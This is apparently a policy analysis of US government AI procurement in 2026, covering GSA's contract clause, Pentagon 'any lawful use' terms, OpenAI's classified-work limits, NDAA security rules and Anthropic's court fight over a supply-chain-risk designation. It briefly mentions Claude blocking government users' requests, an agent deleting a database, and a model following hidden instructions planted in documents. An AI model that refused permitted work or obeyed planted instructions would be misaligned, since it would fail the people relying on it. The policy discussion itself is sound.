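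Before a vendor discontinues or replaces a model, it must also make reasonable efforts to give the agency access to the old and new versions at the same time, for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. An agency could use that time to check whether the new model is easier to trick into giving dangerous answers. The requirement adds little burden for a developer that already gives customers long notice. Anthropic, for example, gave developers 61 days' notice before retiring one version of Claude Sonnet in November 2026. If a contractor depends on another company's model, it must pass on that company's retirement notice within five business days and make best efforts to provide the successor once it is available.

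For AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answering questions, the clause requires a summary of recorded steps, such as which model handled a request and what sources it retrieved. GSA acknowledges that the summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". It would still help an agency find out how an agent came to delete a database or send confidential files to the wrong person. The requirement covers only steps that the system records. A vendor that lacks the capability when it wins the contract can develop it afterwards.

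An agency that dislikes what it finds can suspend the model "at any time". Under the June draft, a suspension would have lasted until the vendor fixed its performance problems, which implied that such problems had to exist. The new wording lets an agency act on a suspicion. If a notice reveals that a filter has failed, for example, officials can switch off the chatbot the same day without first proving a breach. They could also switch it off because the company's chief executive had criticised the president. The constitutional limits on retaliation would still apply, but the company would have to go to court to enforce them.

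A department that has built its benefits system around one model will find this power hard to use, at least until it has tested a substitute.

### What a safer developer gains

A developer gains very little under this clause by being safer than its rivals. GSA requires the same terms of everyone, and the clause gives companies no credit for better tests or stronger safeguards when they compete for a contract. A careful company should find it easier to comply, since it already measures how its safeguards perform and can fill in the notice from existing records. It is also less likely to fail a government safety test. But it will probably find more problems to report.

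The financial penalties are small for cheap models. The president's executive order on "unbiased" AI set no cap on a contractor's liability for decommissioning costs, but GSA has limited it to 25% of the affected order's value. xAI's deal is priced at 42 cents per agency, so the government could recover at most about 10 cents on an order at that price.

Contractors had good reason to want a cap, because a small company could not safely bid for a modest contract if it might have to pay to rebuild a department's computer systems. But a cap set as a percentage of the price gives the most protection to the companies that charge the least, including some of the world's largest AI developers. A fixed minimum, perhaps lower for small businesses, would have avoided this.

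Without changing the clause, GSA could make safety more valuable to developers by running the same safety tests on every chatbot in its catalogue and sharing the results with agencies choosing between them. A developer whose model scored badly might then lose customers to one whose model scored well. Under OMB's 2025 rules, contracts already must not prevent agencies from disclosing test results internally. So far the clause gives GSA the right to collect such results but no duty to collect or use them.

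### Can vendors avoid the clause?

Some companies warned in the summer that they might sell to the government outside GSA. The threat is credible because agencies can also sign contracts directly. GSA designed the June draft for its own government-wide contracts, including the Schedule, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. If the Department of Energy buys a model through its own contract, the department follows its own clause.

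A vendor that left GSA's catalogue would have to negotiate with dozens of agencies, most of which would rather order a chatbot from a list than spend months on a contract of their own. Threatening to leave probably works best for a company whose product agencies already want badly, and less well for a developer that is trying to persuade federal staff to switch from a rival.

Palantir went further and asked GSA to withdraw the clause. It argued that GSA has no independent authority to make a government-wide rule and that the terms were incompatible with normal commercial practice. In its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement warned of a "chilling effect" on contractors' use of AI. PSC asked GSA to phase in the requirements.

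GSA kept the clause. A spokesperson told Will that the agency had been "highly collaborative" and had revised the text to reduce duplicate burdens, clarify contractors' duties and make it more commercially workable. The changes to coverage, open models and data support this account. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, another industry group, saw "many improvements" but thought several terms could still keep technology companies out of the federal market.

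The months of lobbying mostly concerned data, ideology and responsibility for other companies' models. The duty to report weaker safeguards within seven days was in the March draft and stayed in the issued clause. Developers may have found it tolerable because it lets them change their safeguards as they like. A clause that required them to keep a filter at a stated strength, or to get approval before weakening it, would probably have met much more resistance.

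GSA can still revise the clause in the formal rulemaking, or rescind the deviation before then. GSA (2026) requires its purchasing staff to follow its deviations instead of the published regulation, so they could start using a new version quickly. The next draft could add a pass mark for safety tests or bring back the "any lawful" licence, and vendors would have another chance to comment on either.

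## What do defense and intelligence contracts ask of frontier developers?

The "any lawful" licence that GSA scaled back in June 2026 is still Department of Defense policy. The department wants frontier developers to supply secure systems, update them quickly and accept every lawful use of their models. In its announcements and AI strategy, it does not ask them to test for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone make a pathogen.

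In December 2025 Congress told the Defense Department to make its AI contractors protect their models from theft and tampering. This is the closest federal law comes to a frontier safety condition, but there is little public evidence that the department has made it a contract requirement.

### From four suppliers to eight

On July 14, 2025, the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Each had a ceiling of $200 million, which the department was not obliged to spend in full. *Pentagon Awards Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI Contracts* (Bowden, 2025) describes them as two-year contracts. They were other transaction agreements, so most of the FAR did not apply.

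The companies were to develop AI agents for various defense missions. The department also hoped the work would teach the companies what national security agencies need. The announcement credits frontier companies with pioneering work on the risks of AI, but it states no safety terms. Nothing in it suggests that the department compared the four companies' safety practices before choosing them.

A developer could also reach military users without an agreement of its own. CDAO was already offering many commercial models through other companies' platforms, such as Ask Sage, and through the department's own data systems. GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* reports that in December 2025 the department added GenAI.mil, a platform meant to give its three million personnel access to leading models. More than 1.3 million people used it in the first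 five months.

That figure comes from the Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, the May 2026 announcement of the department's most important deals so far. (The Department of Defense has used "Department of War" as a secondary name since September 2025.) Eight companies agreed to put their AI on classified networks: SpaceX (which had by then taken over xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands classified AI work with 8 companies excluding Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic was missing after a contract dispute over limits on military and surveillance uses.

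The department said having many suppliers prevents "AI vendor lock". It could have used the resulting bargaining power to ask for better safety testing. The only condition on the models' use in its announcement is that the companies provide them for "lawful operational use".

### What does the existing screening check?

A company has to pass several checks before its model can run on a classified network. It needs a facility clearance to handle classified information at its own sites. Officials vet the company's senior managers, make sure it can keep secrets, and look at whether foreign owners could control it.

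The network needs a cloud security authorisation. The May agreements cover two of the department's security levels, Impact Levels 6 and 7. Level 6 is for information classified up to secret, and Level 7 is for highly restricted data, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026). An official must also accept the risk of running each system, in a decision called an authorisation to operate.

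The department also tests systems before it uses them, although it doesn't yet have a standard way to assess AI models. Congress has given it until June 2027 to develop one.

| Screening | What it checks | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Facility clearance | Foreign control, the trustworthiness of managers, protection of classified information | How the company's models behave, and how it protects weights that aren't classified |
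| Cloud authorisation | Access controls, encryption and other protection for the department's data | Whether the model gives dangerous or unreliable answers |
| Testing before deployment | Whether the system does its military job and resists attack | Dangerous capabilities that have nothing to do with that job |

A facility clearance may not cover a developer's model weights. Developers train their main models commercially, so the weights are usually not classified, even though a foreign intelligence service would want them. A company could protect a secret Pentagon document perfectly and still keep its weights on a poorly protected server.

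None of these checks would stop the department from buying a model that helps novices make pathogens, because officials designed them to protect military information and operations. A developer can therefore hold every clearance the government offers without having done much of what its own safety framework describes.

### "Any lawful use"

The Department of War (2026) set out its current approach on January 9 in an AI strategy memorandum signed by Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Hegseth told the department's head of acquisition to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, by July 8. The memorandum requires the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

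Hegseth's main reason was speed. His memorandum describes military AI as a race and says that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means getting an AI system to do what its developers and users intend. President Trump also argued, in a June 2026 memorandum on AI and national security, that no company should be able to switch off an AI system because soldiers may depend on it during a mission.

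There is a good case for this. A commander who has planned an operation around an AI tool should not discover halfway through that the supplier's usage policy forbids that use. It would also be hard to manage eight suppliers, each with its own usage policy. Elected officials, unlike company executives, answer to voters for how the military behaves.

"Lawful" is a weak standard for a new technology. Many of the limits on military AI are department policies, not statutes, and the department can change its own policies. A developer that agrees to any lawful use is agreeing to uses that current policy forbids but the department could later allow. A use can also be legal but unwise because the model isn't reliable enough for it, and the developer may know this better than the customer.

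A developer can sign a contract with this term and still test its models for dangerous capabilities, protect their weights and block the public's questions about pathogens.

The memorandum's purchasing criteria may matter more to a developer deciding how to compete. Hegseth named delivery speed and "objectivity" as the "primary" criteria, but not safety. The first is whether the vendor can deliver its latest model within 30 days of public release. The second is how the model scores on objectivity benchmarks, which CDAO was to write within 90 days.

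The clock for the 30-day criterion starts at public release, so a developer that holds a model back for two months to test it loses nothing with the Pentagon. But the criterion hurts a developer that releases a model on March 1 and then wants until mid-April to study how it behaves with military tools and classified data. Public testing cannot reproduce those conditions, and a vendor that takes the time to test under them would look slow.

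The department can also drop its own safeguards quickly. The memorandum lists testing, certification and authorisations to operate among possible "blockers", and it creates a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. At its next meeting, the board could waive a safety test that exists only in department policy, but not one that Congress had written into law.

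### The limits OpenAI reports keeping

OpenAI's contract for classified work allows "all lawful purposes", but the company says its technology still may not be used for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons or to make high-stakes automated decisions. OpenAI published parts of the contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) and claims that the deal has more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified AI.

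These limits rest on a mixture of contract language, technical safeguards and existing law.

| Limit | What the contract says | Technical safeguard | Possible gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass domestic surveillance | No intentional surveillance of US persons, including with purchased personal data | OpenAI's own filters and security-cleared staff | Information about Americans that agencies pick up while watching foreigners |
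| Autonomous weapons | The model may not independently direct them where law or policy requires human control | The model runs only in the cloud, not on the weapon | Weapons for which no rule requires human control |
| High-stakes decisions | The model may not take over decisions that already need a human's approval | OpenAI's own filters and security-cleared staff | Decisions that officials may lawfully automate |

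The surveillance limit is the strongest contractually. OpenAI and the department added to it on March 2, a few days after announcing the deal. The new wording names purchased data, which matters because agencies can buy location records and similar data from brokers. The department also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a separate agreement to use OpenAI's services.

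The weapons limit depends much more on the government's own rules. It applies "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The main policy is Directive 3000.09, which calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service has pointed out that this doesn't require manual human control (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*). A person might decide to deploy a weapon in a particular area, and the weapon could then choose and attack targets by itself. If the directive permits that, the contract may not forbid it.

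OpenAI answers that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood at signing, so later changes won't loosen its limits. The published text supports this fairly well for weapons testing, where it cites the January 2023 version of the directive, but the sentence about human control gives no date. The question soon became practical, because Trump ordered the department to update the directive by early September, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

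OpenAI relies more on its technical safeguards. It runs the model on cloud servers with its own filters, which it can update, and it refuses to supply a version without guardrails. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model installed on the weapon itself. That is probably true of a drone that has lost its radio link, but a drone with a good connection could take instructions from a model in the cloud. OpenAI would then depend on its filters and staff to notice this use.

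A technical safeguard has a big advantage over a contract term because it works without a lawsuit. When a filter blocks a request, the user has to ask for an exception. But if only a contract forbids the request, OpenAI has to discover it on a classified network and then decide whether to end a valuable agreement.

All three limits are conditions the developer has placed on the military's use of the model, whereas a federal safety condition would bind the developer. But the deal is evidence that a developer can accept the government's legal terms and keep control of its safeguards, at least if the government wants the model enough.

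### What the intelligence agencies' rules say now

In NSM-25, his October 2024 national security memorandum on AI, President Biden asked the government's AI Safety Institute to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their public release, covering dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. An accompanying framework barred national security agencies from some uses of AI, such as tracking people solely for exercising their constitutional rights or removing humans from decisions critical to a president's use of nuclear weapons.

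Like OMB's memoranda, the framework bound agencies, not developers. Still, a published list gave developers something specific to cite when negotiating a contract.

Trump rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance" on June 5, 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which is now in force. The new memorandum forbids agencies to use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or carry out unauthorised or unlawful surveillance, but otherwise leaves the details to later documents. A policy for governing AI in national security systems and a classified annex were both due by September 3.

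Trump argued that earlier administrations had slowed the adoption of AI with "undue bureaucracy" and left agencies dangerously dependent on single vendors. The privacy group EPIC replied in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the new document pays only "lip service" to constitutional rights. A ban on unlawful surveillance adds little, since such surveillance is already illegal. The old list was more useful because officials could see which specific actions to avoid.

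NSPM-11 requires more of vendors than NSM-25 did. Agencies must ensure, through contract clauses or other means, that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that personnel depend on for their missions, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. OpenAI's arrangement is hard to reconcile with this requirement, because a filter that blocks a request prevents a use, and an update to the filter might count as a material change. OpenAI signed three months before the memorandum, and a developer negotiating now would probably have more difficulty getting the same terms.

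The rule could also hinder safety. Suppose a developer discovers that a model it supplied to an intelligence agency follows hidden instructions planted in foreign documents. The developer would want to withdraw or patch the model the same day. The government has a legitimate reason to require its approval first, because analysts may be using the model for urgent work. But the contract should name an official who can approve an emergency fix within hours, and NSPM-11 doesn't require that.

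Agencies must, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. This includes work as a subcontractor. An agency head can grant exceptions for up to a year but must report each one to the White House within 30 days. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) interprets the termination requirement as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

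Its mechanism is close to what a strict safety condition would need, because it covers a company's behavior over time, extends to subcontractors and puts a time limit on waivers. It might support safety in some cases, since the memorandum's policies also call for AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". An agency could argue that a developer whose models kept ignoring their operators' instructions had shown the wrong pattern of conduct, but a developer that repeatedly refused certain military work would be a much more obvious target.

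NSPM-11 also tells the department, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to help "willing" companies secure their most advanced AI by sharing intelligence about threats, running joint red-team exercises, helping to vet staff and protecting data centres. This help could be very valuable to a company worried about spies. At present a company only has to be willing, but the government could reserve the help for developers that meet a safety standard. That would make it a selective incentive that doesn't depend on contract revenue.

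### Section 1513

The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, Congress's annual defense policy law, was enacted on December 18, 2025. Section 1513, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), orders the Defense Department to develop a security framework for the AI it acquires and then require contractors to follow it. The framework must address theft, tampering, poisoned training data and insider threats, as well as monitoring and incident reporting.

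This goes further than an ordinary cybersecurity rule. It explicitly covers model weights, along with source code, training data, algorithm details and model evaluation software. It prioritizes the "most highly capable" systems, which sophisticated hackers are most likely to want. For those systems, the strictest requirements must provide protection similar to that of a national security system. The rule also applies to any company with a "contract or other agreement", which includes other transaction agreements like those of July 2025.

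The section might cover the public version of a model as well as the military one. It applies to a system the department acquires and "all associated components involved in the development and deployment lifecycle". If OpenAI adapts a main model for the Pentagon, the original weights are arguably a component of the Pentagon's system. Securing the adapted copy would achieve little if a thief could steal the original from a commercial data centre, so the department could reasonably require protection for both.

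A developer could cite other parts of the text to argue that Congress meant to secure only what the Pentagon uses. The requirements must be "narrowly tailored" as far as practicable, and the department must weigh their benefits against the drawbacks of slowing AI development. Protecting weights like military secrets is also expensive when the same weights serve hundreds of millions of customers from many data centres.

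Section 1513 adequately covers one of the main safety practices, protecting model weights, and partly covers another, incident reporting. It doesn't require tests for dangerous capabilities or safeguards against misuse by customers. A developer could comply in full while selling the public a chatbot that explains how to culture a pathogen.

Section 1513 is still the closest thing to a frontier safety condition in federal law. It is a statute, it singles out the most capable models, and it requires contractors to address a severe danger. It also avoids most doubts about the president's procurement power, because Congress ordered it. OMB's red-teaming requirement was more directly about safety, but it was a memorandum and lasted about six months. GSA's clause makes vendors report weaker safeguards without requiring any particular level of protection.

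### Has the department carried it out?

Congress set no deadline for the framework or the contract rule and asked only for a status update by June 16, 2026. Given Hegseth's January memorandum, Basumallik and colleagues doubted that the department would give security much weight against speed. They thought Congress might have to be "dogged" in checking on the department.

Congress told the department to build the framework on its existing security rules, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which checks defense contractors' cybersecurity. Ferraro's *CMMC for AI* names the new requirement after it. But a purchasing memorandum from the Department of War (2026) cites a later decision, made on July 13, to suspend the scheme's move to its second phase. The department can still write AI rules without the certification scheme, but it would have less to build on.

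The section requires the department to amend its ordinary purchasing rules "or take other similar action". Amending the rules may not be enough either, because most other transaction agreements aren't covered by them. The department would have to write the security terms into each frontier developer's agreement.

Congress may also find it harder to get information from the companies. On November 20, 2026, Trump ordered federal contractors to tell the White House about congressional requests concerning their work with the executive branch, according to Crowell & Moring. Contractors must follow instructions to withhold communications that the White House or the agency considers privileged. A developer might therefore give a committee only a partial answer about how well the Pentagon ensures that it protects its model weights.

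### Other provisions, and the 2027 bill

Section 1533 of the same act requires a team of defense officials to write a standard assessment for the department's AI models by June 2027, covering performance, testing, security and "compliance with ethical principles". The team must also write guidelines for evaluating models the department may buy. The department must assess its major systems by January 2028. Americans for Responsible Innovation says in *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* that it helped keep this section in the final act.

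Congress left the content of the assessment almost entirely to the department, so it could become a real safety test or, just as easily, a check on whether the software is useful. Basumallik and colleagues also point out that a "major" system must have at least 500 users in the department a year, and that systems used only for research don't count. The mandatory assessment might therefore miss a very powerful model that 40 specialists use to plan cyberattacks, but it would cover a widely used assistant that summarises emails. The schedule is also slow enough that developers will probably have replaced every model now on GenAI.mil before the first assessments are finished.

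The fiscal 2027 defense bill would add more rules. Lee (2026) reports in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* that Senate Democrats blocked their chamber's version over the war in Iran, and that the House then passed its own version by 216 votes to 212 in July. Business groups were still lobbying both armed services committees on the bill in October.

The two versions differ somewhat. The House Armed Services Committee included a "Rapid Deployment Framework" for AI models and a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. The Senate committee's version would require competition when the department buys AI hardware and cloud services, favour technology from several vendors and stop contractors from training commercial products on the department's information, according to Traders Union's *Senate NDAA markup adds Warren-backed housing and contractor transparency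 measures*. It also contains detailed rules on autonomous weapons. In *Slotkin Statement on Voting No in the Armed Services Committee* (2026), Senator Elissa Slotkin said her AI Guardrails Act, included in the Senate committee's bill, would set the first limits on the Pentagon's use of AI.

Most of this would govern the military's conduct, or protect its data and bargaining position. The incident programme is the most likely to help with frontier safety, because a failure that soldiers find in a model may also exist in the public version. But Basumallik and colleagues describe it as covering incidents within the department, so officials wouldn't necessarily learn from it about failures the developer found elsewhere.

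Legal limits on the military's own use of AI could still help developers. If Congress passed a law restricting autonomous weapons, a contract allowing "any lawful use" would no longer cover uses that broke it, and a company would not have to defend that limit alone in contract negotiations.

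## What happened when Anthropic kept limits the Pentagon rejected?

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Department of Defense use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two statutes. A federal judge in California struck down one designation in August. An appeals court in Washington upheld the other in September, so Anthropic still cannot supply the department. Civilian agencies can buy from it.

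Anthropic defended both limits as safety measures, while the department considered them a danger to its operations. A frontier safety condition would probably not require either limit, but the dispute is still relevant because the government used its buying power against something a developer had done in the name of safety.

### The negotiations

Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (Northern District of California, 2026) recounts the later history, mostly from undisputed evidence. Anthropic's usage policy for the department was looser than its public one. It allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but had always prohibited the two disputed uses. Those limits were in force when the department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance, after 18 months of vetting, and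 when it signed the July 2025 agreement.

In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. From December to early March, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering.

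Amodei's reasons were partly practical. Anthropic did not think Claude was reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. It also thought AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier if it wanted one without these limits.

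In a January memorandum, Hegseth had already ordered the department to include "any lawful use" terms in its AI contracts, which left Michael little room to compromise. On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, the department would designate it a supply chain risk, or might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits.

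The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was too risky for the department to use and the second that the department could not do without it. On February 26 Amodei announced that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

### The ban

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, Trump posted an order on Truth Social telling every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. Agencies that relied on it, such as the Department of Defense, would have six months to phase it out. Trump accused the company of trying to strong-arm the military into obeying its terms of service.

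A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that the department would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this would bar a firm that cleaned offices on an army base from paying for Claude to write its advertisements.

The formal paperwork came afterwards. On March 2, Michael wrote a four-page memo justifying the designation, and Hegseth signed the determination the next day. Anthropic received the notice on March 4. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft, saying, "I think we are very close here." On March 5 the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and applied the ban to defense contractors' work for the department.

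Civilian agencies acted on the president's post alone. GSA suspended Anthropic's models on its USAi platform, the Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude, and the Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access. One Anthropic partner switched to a rival's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they had doubts about working with it, and the company told the court it could lose billions of dollars in 2026 revenue.

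As of September, Anthropic was the only American company ever to receive such a designation, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

### Two statutes for one exclusion

Hegseth relied on section 3252 of title 10 (armed forces) and section 4713 of title 41 (public contracts) of the US Code. The table summarises the two laws as described in Lin's order and the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

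| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| The risk it addresses | An "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise "subvert" a national security system | "Any person" may sabotage or otherwise "manipulate" information technology |
| Required finding | Exclusion is necessary, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same |
| Other steps | Consult procurement officials and explain the decision to Congress | Give the supplier notice and a chance to respond, which can wait if the need is urgent |
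| What the department can exclude | The supplier's products from national security systems, including through subcontractors | The supplier from the department's contracts, and from subcontracts for work on them |
| Court review | Anthropic sued in a federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit, on a petition filed within 60 days of notice |

Congress wrote section 3252 after a foreign intelligence service got into the department's classified networks through malware on a USB drive, according to Lawfare. Section 4713 comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. An obvious target for either law would be a router manufacturer that might hide a back door for a foreign government.

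Section 3252 does not authorise the secretary to exclude a company from other agencies' contracts or to stop defense contractors from doing unrelated business with it. The government later conceded that Hegseth had no statutory basis for the ban on "any commercial activity".

Because only the D.C. Circuit can review a section 4713 exclusion, Anthropic had to bring two cases. It filed both on March 9.

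### Judge Lin's ruling

On March 26, Lin issued a preliminary injunction blocking the president's order, Hegseth's order and the section 3252 designation. On August 27, she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, finding that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech, denied it due process and violated section 3252.

For its retaliation claim, Anthropic had to show that its speech was a substantial reason for the government's actions. Lin found direct evidence of this in what officials had written. In his post, Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". Michael argued in the memo that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

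The government then had to prove that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused the contract term quietly. Lin held that it had not proved this. The department had worked with the same limits for two years, and no one there had raised a supply chain concern until the dispute became public.

The government argued that it deserved the extra latitude that *Umbehr*, the case of the Kansas trash hauler, gives to a customer dealing with its contractors. Lin replied that the government had gone far beyond what a customer does by permanently barring Anthropic from all federal work and telling private firms to stop trading with it. She added that Anthropic would win even under the more lenient test.

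The due process claim arose because the government had publicly labelled Anthropic a security threat and taken away its right to compete for federal work without first telling the company why or letting it respond. Lin thought a response would have helped, because Michael's memo contained a technical mistake. Michael feared that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation, but according to unrebutted evidence, Anthropic cannot access, change or shut down a model once it is running on the department's systems. The department and its cloud providers also test each new version before approving it. In court, the government stopped defending the claim about mid-operation interference and argued mainly that it no longer trusted Anthropic.

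Lin read section 3252 as aimed at covert sabotage, but Anthropic had stated its terms openly. She wrote that a supplier does not become an adversary by asking probing questions or stubbornly insisting on contract terms. The department had also skipped a required step. It told six congressional committees that no less intrusive measure was available, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered one.

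Lin's August judgment set aside the section 3252 designation, Hegseth's ban on dealings with Anthropic and the steps civilian agencies had taken to carry out the president's order. She did not order the Pentagon to keep using Claude. She accepted that it was free to choose its AI vendors, and her March injunction had expressly allowed it to switch.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the government from the start. On April 8 it refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while it considered the case. In reasoning quoted by MeriTalk, the judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against judicial interference in how the department obtained vital AI during an active military conflict.

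On September 25 the court upheld the designation, two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department had "ample support" for finding a security risk. Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude that stop it from performing certain tasks, and these had blocked government users' requests more than once. There had also been a dispute about whether the contract allowed the department to use Claude in an overseas operation that was already under way. Katsas concluded that this had left the department unsure whether Claude would perform as needed.

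The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. It held that the department had promptly told Anthropic about the exclusion and then given it a fair chance to contest it, though that chance came after the ban took effect. Anthropic told the court on June 4, three months into the exclusion, that it had received the department's decision on reconsideration, according to the docket in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

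On the First Amendment, the majority held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term it considered essential, not for supporting stricter regulation of AI. Lin had focused on different speech, Anthropic's public criticism of the department during the negotiations.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the oral argument in May, she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach by the government" and said she saw no evidence of maliciousness, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao, who called the model "a fundamental black box", were more concerned that it was unpredictable.

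### Why did the courts disagree?

The wording of the statutes explains some of the difference. Section 3252 requires a risk from an "adversary", an odd term for an American company openly bargaining over a contract. Section 4713 covers "any person" who might "manipulate" a product's operation. Read broadly, that includes a developer that trains its model to refuse a request, even with good motives.

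On a narrower reading, "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words before it in section 4713, which include "sabotage" and "maliciously". The law would still cover a router maker that hid a back door, but not a developer that openly trained a model to refuse requests. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's words indicated a different kind of threat. It seems to me that the narrower reading fits ordinary English better, since a law about sabotage is an odd place to regulate a supplier's published terms.

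The judges also drew different conclusions from the same events: Lin saw misunderstandings that the parties had resolved, while the D.C. Circuit saw reasons for a military customer to worry about future refusals. In Lin's account, the dispute over the overseas operation began when an unnamed Anthropic executive made a comment to one of the department's software suppliers. Before the ban, Amodei told the department that Anthropic did not object to that use of Claude. The blocked requests that the government cited repeatedly in California came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

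### Where the cases stand

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required and that the ruling conflicts with Lin's.

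The petition was still pending in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicts that the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The government appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, which paused the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. That appeal was still open in October, according to Clearinghouse.

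For now, the department does not have to buy Claude, and its contractors may not use Claude on defense contracts, though they can use it for other customers. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, warns that the ruling leaves contractors less certain about what counts as a supply chain risk.

### The Pentagon's case

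A military cannot safely depend on a supplier that reserves a say over lawful operations. Suppose officers are using Claude to find missile launchers in drone footage, and they want it to pass targets directly to a weapon. The officers and Anthropic might disagree about whether this is "lethal autonomous warfare", and they would have to settle the question while the launchers were moving. Michael told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said in December that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond the two limits. But even a rarely used exception process could fail when officers most needed it.

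The department also cannot determine everything a model has been trained to refuse by inspecting its weights. A developer with strong views about war might train those views into the next version, perhaps without intending to affect military work. Testing would catch some of these refusals, but probably not all.

But this concern applies to every frontier developer. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. If opacity justified excluding Anthropic, the department would have to exclude OpenAI and Google too.

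A better argument for a formal exclusion is that Claude could remain in contractors' products after the department cancelled its own agreement. Lin answered that ordinary rules already restrict subcontracts with companies the government has barred. But the rule she cited exempts commercial off-the-shelf products, and Claude might qualify as one. The department could still have written a contract clause forbidding the use of Claude in specific military systems, which would have been much narrower than treating the company as a potential saboteur.

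### Anthropic's case

Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons was partly a warning that its model was unsafe for that use. A developer often knows better than its customers where its model fails. If an aircraft manufacturer says that a plane is unsafe above a certain altitude, an air force can test the plane itself or buy another one. Punishing the manufacturer for the warning would gain the air force nothing and might make other manufacturers less candid.

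Amodei had offered to help the department move to another supplier, so Anthropic was not trying to force it to remain a customer on the company's terms. The government "doesn't need extraordinary powers to break up with a vendor," as Lawfare put it.

The government's other actions also make its fear of sabotage hard to believe. It planned to keep using Claude for up to six months, including during active military operations. In April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model. Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency, part of the Department of Defense, had begun deploying Mythos.

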